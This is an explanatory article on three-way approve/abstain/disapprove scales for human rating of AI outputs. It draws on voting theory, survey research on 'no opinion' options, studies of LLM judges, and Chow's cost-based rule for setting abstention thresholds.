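# Three-way rating scales with abstention for human evaluation of AI outputs

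## What raters are asked, and what a third option changes

In human rating of AI outputs, people called raters judge what an AI system has produced, such as an answer to a question, a summary or a piece of code. Developers rely on their judgments when no program can check the output the way it can check a sum, as with a letter of condolence. Raters most often use a binary scale, which offers two verdicts, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, or pass and fail. A three-way scale adds a third answer, abstain, which records that the rater gives neither approval nor disapproval.

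### Who the raters are and where their answers go

Raters may be paid annotators, experts in a field such as medicine or law, or ordinary users of the product. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). AI companies usually reach these workers through data vendors. The buyer and vendor first agree on written instructions, which can cover corner cases in great detail, and the vendor then delivers judgements in weekly batches. Lambert writes that delivery typically takes six weeks and that a smaller contract is worth about $500,000. He expects the buyer to discard much of the early data because of poor quality.

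Volunteers do the rating on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can compare AI models. Arena's *FAQ* describes the volunteers as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

Raters usually see a request and one or more responses to it, sometimes with the whole conversation. In an early interface at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, annotators talked with the model, chose between two candidate replies, and could add notes or a rating of the conversation. Lambert calls the design of such interfaces more an art than a science, because researchers have not studied well how small changes to the screen affect what people do. A designer who adds a third button therefore has little direct evidence about its effects.

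Raters' answers have several uses, including training AI systems and ranking them on leaderboards. For training, developers fit a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict what score a person would give, and then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Any habit raters fall into can pass through the reward model into the finished product. For its leaderboard, Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests that assigns each system a strength and makes the probability of A beating B depend on the gap between their strengths.

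Ratings also inform test reports and release decisions. AI companies place unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and Arena tells its users that their feedback can influence which of these models go forward. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The uses of ratings have begun to overlap. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, on July 30, 2026 the site began ranking models with reward models built from millions of its users' preferences.

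### The formats in use

The familiar binary format is a pair of thumbs under a chatbot's reply. Lambert (current edition, September 2026) lists this kind of feedback on a single response among the most common techniques for models in public use, citing the demonstration site of Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, as an example. Most such buttons are optional, and a user who presses neither leaves a blank. The user may have found the reply middling, been unable to judge it, or never noticed the buttons, and the log looks the same in each case. A blank therefore differs from an abstention, which a user chooses and the system records.

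In a paired comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. ChatGPT has shown users two replies this way, and Lambert reproduces a case in which they were so similar in content that a preference between them would carry little information. Arena's main mode also uses paired comparison. The user types a prompt, reads the replies of two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the names (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, version of September 22, 2026). Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official ranking.

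Arena's voters can say that one response is better, that the two are tied, or that both are bad, according to a guide from the chatbot vendor Botnation with figures from July 2026. The site described the same choices to users when it was still called LMArena. Both of the extra options are verdicts about the outputs. A tie means that neither response is better, and "both bad" means that neither is good enough. A voter who cannot follow the mathematics in either response has no accurate option, and may well choose the tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a related question, whether a draw on such a site should count as evidence that two models are equally strong.

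An annotation tool from NVIDIA separates these cases. Annotators compare two anonymous answers to a question, for instance about a video clip of driving. They can rate their preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, mark both answers as bad, or skip the comparison. Skipping is the closest option to abstaining, but annotators may also skip just because they want an easier item.

Raters give more detail on multi-point scales. Lambert's example for a single response runs from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent", and defines 3 as acceptable but nothing special. The 3 is in the middle, like abstention on a three-way scale, but it means that the rater has judged the response and found it middling. A rater who cannot tell whether the response is true has no suitable number to choose. Raters can also compare pairs of responses on multi-point scales. A five-point version has a tie at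 its centre, while Anthropic's early work used eight points, which left no midpoint for a tie. The developers still reduced the eight grades to a binary signal when they trained the reward model, so the model did not learn from the finer distinctions.

### Approve, abstain and disapprove in voting theory

The theory behind the three-way scale comes from the study of elections. It starts with approval voting, in which each voter marks every candidate they approve of and the candidate with the most marks wins. A missing mark is ambiguous, because the voter may dislike the candidate, feel indifferent, or know nothing about them.

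Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, compared approval voting with a version that lets voters vote for each candidate, vote against them, or abstain. The candidate with the largest net number of votes wins. Felsenthal concluded that a voter whose ballot could decide the election would prefer to have all three choices but would never abstain. To see why, suppose a voter prefers X in a race between X and Y. Voting for X and against Y shifts the gap between them by two votes, while abstaining on either one reduces the shift to one vote. A voter who cares only about the result therefore loses influence by abstaining. Felsenthal found that if everyone votes this way, the outcome is the same as under approval voting.

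Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, nevertheless argued for the same ballot under the name of evaluative voting, with scores of −1, 0 and +1. He conceded that approval voting would be the simplest and best rule if people sorted all candidates into approved and disapproved, but he doubted that they do. His evidence for a middle position was that committee members sometimes abstain even though they have turned up and know that their vote may matter. He attributed this to neutrality, but he gave no figures, and members can also abstain out of ignorance or a conflict of interest. The example is better evidence that people want a third option than of what they mean by it.

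Hillinger also found a much older precedent in the Republic of Venice, which used its procedures for choosing a doge from 1268 to 1789. In some Venetian elections, electors could cast one of three balls, for favour, opposition or doubt. Sometimes a doubt ball meant that the matter needed more discussion and led to a postponement, and in other elections the officials left it out of the count.

The formal treatment came from Alcantud and Laruelle (2014), in *Dis&approval voting*. They score approval as +1, disapproval as −1 and everything else as 0, and the highest total wins. For a single AI output the same total is its net approval: approvals minus disapprovals, with abstentions counted as zero. Alcantud and Laruelle proved that this is the only rule that meets three conditions at once (given that it treats all voters alike):

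- Compensation: if every candidate has exactly as many approvals as disapprovals, all the candidates tie for first place.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the candidates whom that voter approves win. If the voter approves of nobody, the candidates left in the middle win, and if the voter disapproves of everybody, all tie.
- Consistency: if two separate groups vote and their sets of winners overlap, then the two groups voting together elect exactly the candidates in the overlap.

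Consistency is useful to someone who collects ratings because two batches of raters with the same favourite will still have that favourite after pooling. Compensation, which makes one disapproval cancel one approval, is the condition to examine before borrowing the rule. Alcantud and Laruelle show with an example that a weaker condition would allow other weightings. Suppose that one of six voters approves of the first candidate and five abstain on him, while three approve of the second candidate and three disapprove. Net approval puts the first ahead, by 1 to 0, but a rule that counts each approval double puts the second ahead, by 3 to 2. A hospital that rates medical answers might have good reason to weight disapprovals more heavily, and the proof excludes that weighting only because it breaks compensation.

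Felsenthal's voter also wants somebody to win, while a rater who assesses one output against a standard normally has no candidate to support. Hillinger makes this distinction between preferences and judgements, using the example of a teacher whose marks should reflect a pupil's grasp of the subject, not whether the teacher likes the pupil. The argument that nobody should ever abstain is therefore persuasive only for raters who have a stake in the result. Even voters do not follow it closely. Alcantud and Laruelle cite an experiment during French presidential elections in which people used the abstention option, and suggest that these voters preferred it to giving a random or false opinion.

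Their middle option, however, covers indifference, abstention and "do not know", and the rule also assigns it to any candidate the voter leaves blank. This doesn't weaken the proof, but in a rating project it would merge neutral ratings, abstentions and skipped items into a single zero.

### Why −1, 0, +1 and 0, 1, 2 are the same scale

Some systems store the three answers as −1, 0 and +1, and others as 0, 1 and 2. If every rater marks every item, both versions produce the same ranking (leaving aside that voters respond somewhat differently to the two sets of labels). The second version adds one point to each mark, so with ten raters every output gains ten points.

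The equivalence fails when some items have more marks than others. Suppose ten raters give output A six approvals, one abstention and three disapprovals, while twenty raters give output B eight approvals, five abstentions and seven disapprovals.

| Output | Marks | Total on −1, 0, +1 | Total on 0, 1, 2 | Average on −1, 0, +1 | Average on 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
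| B | 20 | 1 | 21 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

A leads on the first set of totals and B leads on the second, only because B received ten more marks. Dividing each total by its number of marks makes the two rankings agree. Blanks cause a similar error if the software stores them as 0, because 0 means abstention on one scale and disapproval on the other.

### Credence, calibration and coverage

Whether abstaining was sensible depends on how sure the rater was. A rater's credence, p, is the probability the rater assigns to the output being acceptable. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the facts. If a well-calibrated rater gives many outputs a credence of 0.9, about nine in ten of them are acceptable. For verdicts, calibration means how often outputs deserve the verdicts they receive. Coverage is the share of items on which raters give a verdict instead of abstaining.

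A rater might read 20 answers to tax questions and give ten of them a credence of 0.9, six a credence of 0.5 and four a credence of 0.25. She is perfectly calibrated if an accountant then checks them all and finds that nine of the ten, three of the six and one of the four are acceptable.

On a three-way scale she might approve of the ten, disapprove of the four and abstain on the six. Her coverage is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and 12 of her 14 verdicts are right, which is 86%. On a binary scale she has to approve or disapprove of each of the six. If she approves of them all, her coverage is 100% and 15 of her 20 verdicts are right, or 75%. The binary scale adds three correct verdicts and three wrong ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes these six approvals from the ten she was nearly sure of.

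The example depends on her knowing which answers she is unsure about. If only five of the ten answers she confidently approved had deserved approval, the abstain button would not have helped, because she would have seen no reason to press it.

### A rater's abstention and a model's

In AI research, abstention also means an AI system's own decision not to answer, and this sense has a larger literature. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define it as a response that refrains from directly answering the question, for example by admitting that it doesn't know or pointing out that the question is unanswerable. They tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and they distinguish abstention from refusals based on safety, policy or copyright.

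One of their examples shows that a model and a rater can have reason to abstain in different cases. A dog's owner has a prescription of 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The model should abstain or ask for the weight, and a rater who sees it do so can confidently approve the reply instead of abstaining. Conversely, a model may state a dose while a rater who knows nothing about veterinary drugs has good reason to abstain. A dataset that labels both kinds of abstention "abstain" will confuse anyone who analyses it later.

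### The case for forcing an answer and the case for an exit

Critics of the binary scale say it hides doubt. A rater who is guessing and one who is sure can both give a thumbs up, and whoever uses the ratings to train a model or decide on a release cannot tell the two apart. An abstention marks the item as needing a second reader or a specialist.

Defenders of the binary scale can argue that letting raters abstain invites them to stop thinking. Abstaining takes a second, while checking a long answer may take ten minutes, and the hard items that raters would most like to skip are often the ones for which the developer wanted human judgement. Weak opinions are also useful when combined. If eleven raters each have a 60% chance of being right about an output and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all eleven abstain, the developer learns only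 that the item was hard.

Much depends on whether raters err independently. When a fluent but false answer misleads most raters in the same way, forcing more of them to vote makes the wrong verdict look better supported. The value of a forced guess therefore depends on whether unsure raters still lean towards the truth. That probably differs between tone, which any reader can judge, and a dosage, which only a specialist can check.

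## Choosing what the middle option means and how to word it

The designer of a three-way scale has to decide what the middle option means, because raters will choose it for different reasons. They may have evidence too weak to judge from, lack expertise in the subject, or find the output middling. The criterion may be ambiguous, or the question may not apply to the output. Each reason calls for a different response from the designer, and a count of middle answers doesn't show which response is needed.

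### One medical reply, five reasons

Suppose a woman taking lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that a few days at the normal dose is usually fine if her kidneys are healthy, that regular use can raise her blood pressure, and that current guidelines support this advice. A rater with no medical training finds the reply sensible and well written, but he chooses the middle option when asked whether it is acceptable.

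A rater may abstain because the evidence is too weak. For example, a reply might mention guidelines without linking to them, and the rater could check the claim if he had the text. The designer should then give him the guidelines, a search tool or more time, and ask again. Four more lay raters shown the same screen will probably abstain too, or guess.

The rater may also lack the expertise to judge the reply, even with the guideline open. A pharmacist would notice that the reply lacks a question about whether the woman takes a diuretic. This matters because adding ibuprofen to those two drugs can injure the kidneys. The designer should send the reply to a pharmacist and count the lay rater's answer as neither approval nor disapproval. If lay raters abstain on half of drug questions for this reason, the designer should stop assigning them drug questions.

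A rater may think a reply to a patient is middling because it is clear enough but puts the warning too late. That judgment is a neutral rating, and the designer loses information by recording it as an abstention. On a three-way scale, it is better to state the bar for approval in the instructions, for instance that raters should approve a reply if they would be content for the patient to receive it unedited. Most middling replies then fall above or below that bar. A designer who needs degrees of quality should use a multi-point scale and offer abstention separately.

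The word "acceptable" may be the problem, because it is ambiguous. It could mean that the reply answers the question, which this one does, or that the reply is safe for anyone who might ask the same thing, in which case the rater would want it to send the user to a pharmacist first. Routing the item to an expert would not help, because a pharmacist could hesitate for the same reason. The designer has to rewrite the criterion or split it into two questions.

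Finally, the question may not apply. Many projects ask the same questions about every output, and one of them might be whether the chatbot corrected its earlier mistake. If a conversation contains only one reply, there is no earlier mistake to correct. The designer should exclude that conversation from the results for that question and, where possible, stop showing the question when it doesn't apply.

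### When the question does not apply

Storing "not applicable" as a zero can reverse a ranking. Suppose developers test two chatbots in 100 conversations each and ask raters whether the chatbot recovered from its errors. Raters approve (+1) if it did, disapprove (−1) if it didn't, and press the middle button if it made no errors.

| Chatbot | Conversations with an error | Recovered | Did not recover | Average where an error occurred | Average over all 100 |
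|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| D | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Chatbot C makes fewer errors than D and recovers from a larger share of them, but it scores lower than D when error-free conversations count as zeros.

The public FED dataset has a question of this kind. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), who introduced the dataset in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, had people rate conversations on several qualities, including whether the system could recover from its errors. An N/A answer to that question most naturally means that the system made no errors, which is a favorable result. It could also mean that the annotator could not tell whether a strange remark was an error. Anyone reusing such data should read a sample of the N/A conversations before deciding how to count them.

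Automatic judges, AI models that rate the outputs of other AI systems, often get a similarly mixed option. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several such judges on seven benchmarks, including FED. On the graded criteria, most of the judges could choose a single option worded "Cannot assess / not applicable". A judge that picks it for error recovery may have found no errors, or may have been unable to tell whether there were any.

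Rao and Callison-Burch leave these answers out when they compute a judge's accuracy, and they compare two judges only on the items that both scored. This is a fair way to compare judges, but it works less well for measuring the chatbots, because the option covers both inapplicable items and items that a judge could not assess. Dropping the inapplicable items is correct. The items that a judge could not assess may be the hardest, though, and dropping them can make a chatbot look better than it is.

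### When two verdicts are both defensible

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied criteria that can be read in several ways. They call it rating indeterminacy when a rater could consider more than one rating of the same item reasonable or correct. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater must select exactly one rating. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with response sets, where the rater marks every rating they consider defensible.

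Forced choice can make disagreement among raters look the same as a criterion that is too loose to decide the case. Suppose 100 raters say whether each of two comments is toxic. For the first, 50 raters think only "yes" is defensible and 50 think only "no" is. For the second, all 100 think either answer is defensible, and they pick at random when they have to choose one. Forced choice gives about 50 votes each way for both comments. If raters instead give response sets, marking every answer they consider defensible, 50% endorse "yes" for the first comment and 100% endorse it for the second.

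To choose an automatic judge, developers usually collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to one "gold" label, often by majority, and keep the judge that agrees with the gold labels most often. This can go wrong because people and models may settle open cases in opposite directions. The following invented example has 100 comments and two candidate judges.

| Comments | Ratings that people find defensible | People's forced choice | Judge X | Judge Y |
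|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 10 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 10 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 20 | Both | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |

Judge Y agrees with people's forced choices on 90 comments and Judge X on only 80, so the usual procedure selects Y. However, Y misses half of the comments that everyone considers toxic, while X disagrees with people only on comments where they would accept either answer. Moderators who want to remove everything a reasonable reader could call toxic have 40 comments to remove, of which X catches all and Y catches 10.

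Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected through validation with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This is the largest gap they report, so the gap in a typical project is probably smaller.

An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), attributes variation in human ratings to real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the way people pick one rating when several seem reasonable. It proves that forced-choice answers reveal which sets of ratings people find reasonable only if the scale has an option for every possible set. Adding raters does not fix a scale that lacks those options, even if the raters never make a mistake.

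A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets ("yes" alone, "no" alone, and both), so one extra option is enough to cover them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding "Maybe" and telling raters to select it whenever they find both answers reasonable. The three-way scale does better here than a more detailed scale, since a five-point scale would need 31 options to cover every combination of ratings, or 15 if raters could only combine neighbouring ones.

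The third option also reduced the number of ratings needed in their simulations. One rating per item with "Maybe" on the scale selected automatic judges about as well as three without it. This result assumed that raters make no errors and use "Maybe" only for its stated purpose. If real raters also choose it when they are tired or know nothing about the subject, the answers no longer show which criteria are loose, and the saving may disappear.

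The same paper includes a case study on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity. In the data that Guerdan and colleagues could recover, "not toxic" and "hard to say" form a single category, so it is impossible to tell which raters were unsure. They therefore tested different assumptions about what share of the people in that category would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. Raising the assumed share from zero to 5% doubled the estimated proportion of toxic comments.

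Assuming a 30% share also changed which automatic judge was best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still ranked first on the usual agreement measure, but its decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched those based on human ratings 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Nobody knows whether the true share is as high as 30%. As a plausibility check, Guerdan and colleagues looked at the five judges' own answers, which implied a share of 32% for Sonnet, 44% for Mistral Small, and between 4% and 11% for the other three. Because these answers come from models and vary widely, they are weak evidence about people. If the original project had stored "hard to say" separately, the analysts could have made far fewer assumptions.

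A defender of forced choice can also object to how Guerdan and colleagues test judges. They check whether a judge's decisions match those that human response sets would produce, which naturally favors response-set methods. In the invented example, a website that removes only indisputably toxic comments would want 20 removals. Judge X would then delete 20 comments too many and Judge Y would leave up 10 too many, so Y would be the better choice. Response sets make the choice of removal policy explicit, but the website still has to make that choice.

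When many raters report that both verdicts are defensible, the designer still has to find out why. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The designer can resolve ambiguity by showing raters more context, such as the earlier messages in a conversation, and vagueness by defining the concept, preferably with examples of borderline cases and the verdict each should receive.

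### What survey research shows about "no opinion" and midpoints

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Supporters expect it to improve the data by removing answers that people would otherwise invent. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys. Some respondents received a question with the option and others received the same question without it.

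People with less education chose the option more often, as did people who put little effort into the interview and people who answered in secret instead of aloud. Respondents also chose it more often on questions late in the survey. Several of these patterns suggest what survey researchers call satisficing, or giving an answer that is just good enough to get past the question.

Krosnick and colleagues then checked whether the option improved the remaining answers. If it removed invented opinions, people who had the option should have given more stable answers when interviewers asked again later, and they should have responded more sensibly when the researchers changed a relevant detail of the question. The researchers found neither improvement. Leaving out the option did not measurably reduce answer quality, and including it probably lost some real opinions.

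This is some of the best evidence for binary scales, and the conditions resemble rating work, where raters usually click their answers in private and often judge hundreds of items in a session. A designer should expect fatigue to cause some abstentions, and should estimate how many by comparing the abstention rate at the start and end of a session.

The comparison is limited because the surveys asked about people's own attitudes, on which the respondent is the authority. A rater who judges medical advice can be wrong about the facts, even if their answers are stable. A lay rater who finds the ibuprofen reply convincing today will probably find it convincing next month, and will approve it both times despite the missing question about diuretics. The results of Krosnick and colleagues therefore apply best to judgements of taste, such as whether a reply is pleasant to read.

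In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" whether they held a neutral view or had no opinion on the issue. The vast majority had no opinion. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith call such answers "face-saving don't knows", because the midpoint lets people avoid admitting that they don't know. Moving these answers into a "don't know" category significantly changed the survey's results.

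The people who used the midpoint to hide a "don't know" tended to express more interest in the topic, so laziness does not explain this pattern well. One plausible reason is that admitting ignorance is more embarrassing for someone who has just claimed to be interested. Paid raters have a stronger motive, since they may fear losing work if they answer "I don't know". If a screen offers "neutral" but no clear way to say "I can't judge this", many of the neutral answers will probably be hidden abstentions.

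The two studies identify opposite errors. Some people say they have no opinion when a little thought would have produced one, and others claim a neutral opinion when they have none. Changing the label on the middle button may reduce one of these errors, but it doesn't show which one a particular rater has made, as a follow-up question can. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith show that a short follow-up question is enough to change the findings.

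### Whether the labels show a minus sign

The scales −1, 0, +1 and 0, 1, 2 are arithmetically equivalent when everyone marks every item, but people use them differently. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence from an experiment held alongside the official vote in the 2012 French presidential election. Voters were invited to grade all of the candidates, and different groups used different scales, including these two.

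The same candidate came first on both scales, but some other candidates' scores differed. Polarising candidates, whom people tend to either love or reject, scored about the same on both. Broadly liked candidates did slightly better on the scale with a negative grade, and little-known candidates did much better. Baujard and colleagues attribute the differences partly to what a negative grade symbolises. Many voters seem willing to give an unfamiliar candidate the lowest grade when it is 0, but hesitate when it is −1 and looks like an accusation.

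Blanks also counted differently on the two scales, which makes the size of this effect hard to judge. A blank counted as the middle grade on −1, 0, +1 and as the lowest grade on 0, 1, 2. Suppose 100 voters consider a little-known candidate, 70 leave the line blank, and the other 30 divide equally among the three grades. The candidate averages 0 on −1, 0, +1, which is the middle grade, but 0.3 on 0, 1, 2, where the middle grade is 1. The 30 voters who gave a grade behaved identically on both scales, so the whole difference comes from the blanks.

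Few raters can judge an AI output on an obscure topic, such as a rare tax rule, so it gets many middle marks and blanks, as a little-known candidate does in an election. Its score then depends heavily on how the software treats those marks and blanks. Raters should therefore see words such as "approve" and "disapprove" instead of numbers, and the software can convert the words into numbers later.

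### The Gemini skipping rule

If a project removes the option to skip tasks, raters may have to judge responses outside their expertise. *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (TechCrunch, December 2024) reports such a change for people who rate Gemini's responses on criteria such as truthfulness. The raters worked through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Earlier guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise for it, for example in coding or mathematics.

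According to TechCrunch, raters under the new guidelines were not allowed to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant background. They could still skip a task if the prompt or response was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. TechCrunch raised the concern that people with no medical background would be rating answers about rare diseases. One contractor had assumed that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

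Google replied that raters work on many products and judge style and format as well as content. It also said that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work.

The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive. A rater who knows nothing about cardiology can still judge whether an answer about a heart condition is readable and well organised, and skipping the task loses that information. But the argument does not apply to truthfulness, because lay raters may all make the same mistake. The notes could help, but only if someone reads them and separates the affected ratings from the rest.

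A better design would ask about style and truthfulness separately, with an option to abstain on each. The rater could then approve the layout, abstain on the medical claims and give lack of expertise as the reason. This would also improve on the old rule of skipping the task, which leaves no judgement on style and often no record of the rater's reason.

### How automatic judges use a third option

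Merely offering a third option can change how language models answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When the researchers added "Unknown" to the choices, the models selected it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

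Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on. The models got about 66% of them right, where guessing would give 50%. Without the option, they got about 79% of the full set right, so the abstentions fell on harder questions. The models in this experiment were answering questions, not judging outputs, but a developer who gives an automatic judge a third option should run the same check by removing the option and comparing the verdicts.

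Other judges rarely choose the middle option. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, used GPT-4.1 to judge 5,103 paired comparisons from Search Arena, a site for comparing models that can search the web. Human voters had called 20.5% of the comparisons ties and rated both responses bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties.

The model's instructions may explain part of the gap between it and the human voters. The model had to declare a tie if both responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, a narrow condition, and it had no separate option for two bad responses. Human voters had that option and could call a tie for any reason. Before comparing an automatic judge's middle answers with people's, a developer should make sure that both have the same options and definitions.

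### A sample question with follow-up reasons

For the ibuprofen reply, the screen could ask: "Would you be content for the person who asked this to receive this reply as it stands?" The rater has three answers:

- Yes, I approve.
- No, I disapprove.
- I can't judge this reply.

The third label describes the rater's position and contains no word, such as "neutral" or "average", that could be read as a verdict on the reply. A short instruction above the buttons can cover middling replies: "If the reply is so-so, decide whether it is good enough to send, and answer yes or no."

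A rater who chooses the third answer then sees a second question, "What stopped you?", with these reasons:

- I would need information that isn't on the screen.
- I would need knowledge or training that I don't have.
- I could defend both yes and no, depending on how I read the question.
- The question doesn't fit this reply.
- The reply is neither good nor bad.
- Something else.

The fifth reason is meant to catch neutral ratings. When a rater selects it, the screen can return to the original question and repeat the instruction about so-so replies. For the first three reasons, the screen should prompt the rater to say what information is missing, which subject they would need to know, or what the two readings are, because the designer needs these details to act on the abstention. The first five reasons should be shuffled for each rater so that tired raters who pick the top one don't inflate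 the count for any single reason.

The extra question takes a few seconds, which may discourage some lazy abstentions. It may also lead an honest but hurried rater to guess "yes". The designer can reduce this risk by also asking for a short reason after a random sample of approvals and disapprovals, so that abstaining is not the only answer that leads to more work.

The software should store the answer and the reason in separate fields, with another code for items the rater left blank. Analysts can merge these categories later, but they can't separate them if the software recorded only a zero. For the reply about ibuprofen, the record would show an abstention, the reason "knowledge or training that I don't have" and the word "medicines", so project staff could send the reply to a pharmacist.

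## Setting the point at which a rater should abstain

Raters can learn from a clear label what abstaining means, but not how unsure they need to be before they abstain. One rater may approve a reply that she thinks is 70% likely to be acceptable, while another would still abstain at 85%. Their ratings will then differ even if they hold the same opinion of every reply. A designer can give them a common standard by estimating how bad each kind of mistake is compared with an abstention.

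### Chow's rule

Engineers first worked out this calculation for machines, but the same arithmetic works for a human rater. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. He gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the best rule under those weights. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the cost model that researchers now use for classifiers that may abstain.

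Suppose that a correct verdict costs nothing, a false approval costs *a*, a false disapproval costs *b*, and an abstention costs *c*. A rater whose credence is *p* faces these expected costs:

- Approving costs (1 − p)a, because the output is unacceptable with probability 1 − p.
- Disapproving costs pb, because the output is acceptable with probability p.
- Abstaining costs c in either case.

The rater should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Approving has no greater expected loss than abstaining when (1 − p)a ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/a. Disapproving has no greater expected loss than abstaining when pb ≤ c, or p ≤ c/b. The abstention band is the range of credences between these two cut-offs, where she should abstain.

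The band exists only if the lower cut-off is below the upper one, meaning c/b < 1 − c/a, which simplifies to c < ab/(a + b). On a binary scale, the rater should approve when p is at least a/(a + b), the point where both verdicts have the same expected loss, ab/(a + b). A well-chosen binary verdict never has a higher expected loss than this, so the rater should never abstain if c is larger.

For a medical chatbot, a false approval might send a patient bad advice, while a false disapproval only throws away a good reply. Suppose the penalties are a = 4 for a false approval, b = 1 for a false disapproval and c = 0.5 for abstaining. On a binary scale, the cut-off for approving is a 4/5, or 0.8, probability that the reply is good. On the three-way scale, the rater should approve at 0.875 or above, disapprove at 0.5 or below, and abstain in between.

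| Credence | Cost of approving | Cost of disapproving | Cost of abstaining | Best binary verdict | Best three-way answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Disapprove | Disapprove |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Disapprove | Abstain |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Approve | Abstain |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Approve | Approve |

Raters would probably not find this band by intuition. Someone who is 85% sure that a reply is fine doesn't feel undecided, yet she should abstain. Someone who thinks the reply is slightly more likely to be bad than good should disapprove. The instructions therefore need to state the cut-offs in ordinary words. For this project, they could tell raters to approve only if they expect at least seven out of eight such replies to be acceptable, and to disapprove if the reply is at least as likely to be bad as good.

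### What an abstention costs

The value of c depends on what the project does with the item after a rater abstains. In the medical example, suppose one unit of cost is $10, so a false approval costs $40 and a false disapproval costs $10.

If the project sends the reply to a pharmacist who charges $5 and is always right, c is 0.5, as in the table. The designer should raise c to account for delay and any mistakes the pharmacist makes. At a fee of $8 or more, the band disappears and the lay rater has no reason to abstain.

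A second lay rater may cost more overall than the pharmacist, despite his lower fee. Suppose he charges $1, his verdict is final, and he is right 75% of the time whether or not the reply is acceptable. For a reply with a credence of 0.7, he has a 17.5% chance of wrongly disapproving, which adds 0.175 to the expected cost. He also has a 7.5% chance of wrongly approving, which adds 0.3 because that error is four times as bad. His fee adds another 0.1, so the abstention costs 0.575, more than it would with the pharmacist. He may do even worse in practice if the feature of the reply that confused the first rater also confuses him.

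Discarding the item can cost very little when the project has plenty of others. If a replacement costs $1 to rate, c appears to be only 0.1, which moves the cut-offs to 0.975 and 0.1. But raters who abstain between those cut-offs will abstain on most of the replacements too, so the project may pay for many items before it gets one verdict, and it will lose the hard items first.

If the software withholds every reply that lacks an approval, abstaining has the same result as disapproving. The designer of such a system should either give abstentions their own follow-up or remove the option to abstain.

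Some projects choose the threshold directly instead of estimating losses. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, assume that whoever commissions the work sets a threshold T in advance, based on the budget and the desired label quality. A worker should answer when her confidence in her best answer is above T and otherwise skip the question. This matches Chow's rule when both errors have a loss of 1 and T = 1 − c. Shah and Zhou add that the right T may depend on how the project combines answers from several workers.

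*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) analyses projects that take a majority vote and pay the same for an abstention as for a label. Its estimate of the number of raters needed for a reliable majority is proportional to 1/(2μ − 1)², where μ is the raters' average accuracy. If the project accepts labels only from raters whose accuracy is at least T, and these raters make up a share η of the crowd, the estimate becomes proportional to 1/((2T − 1)²η).

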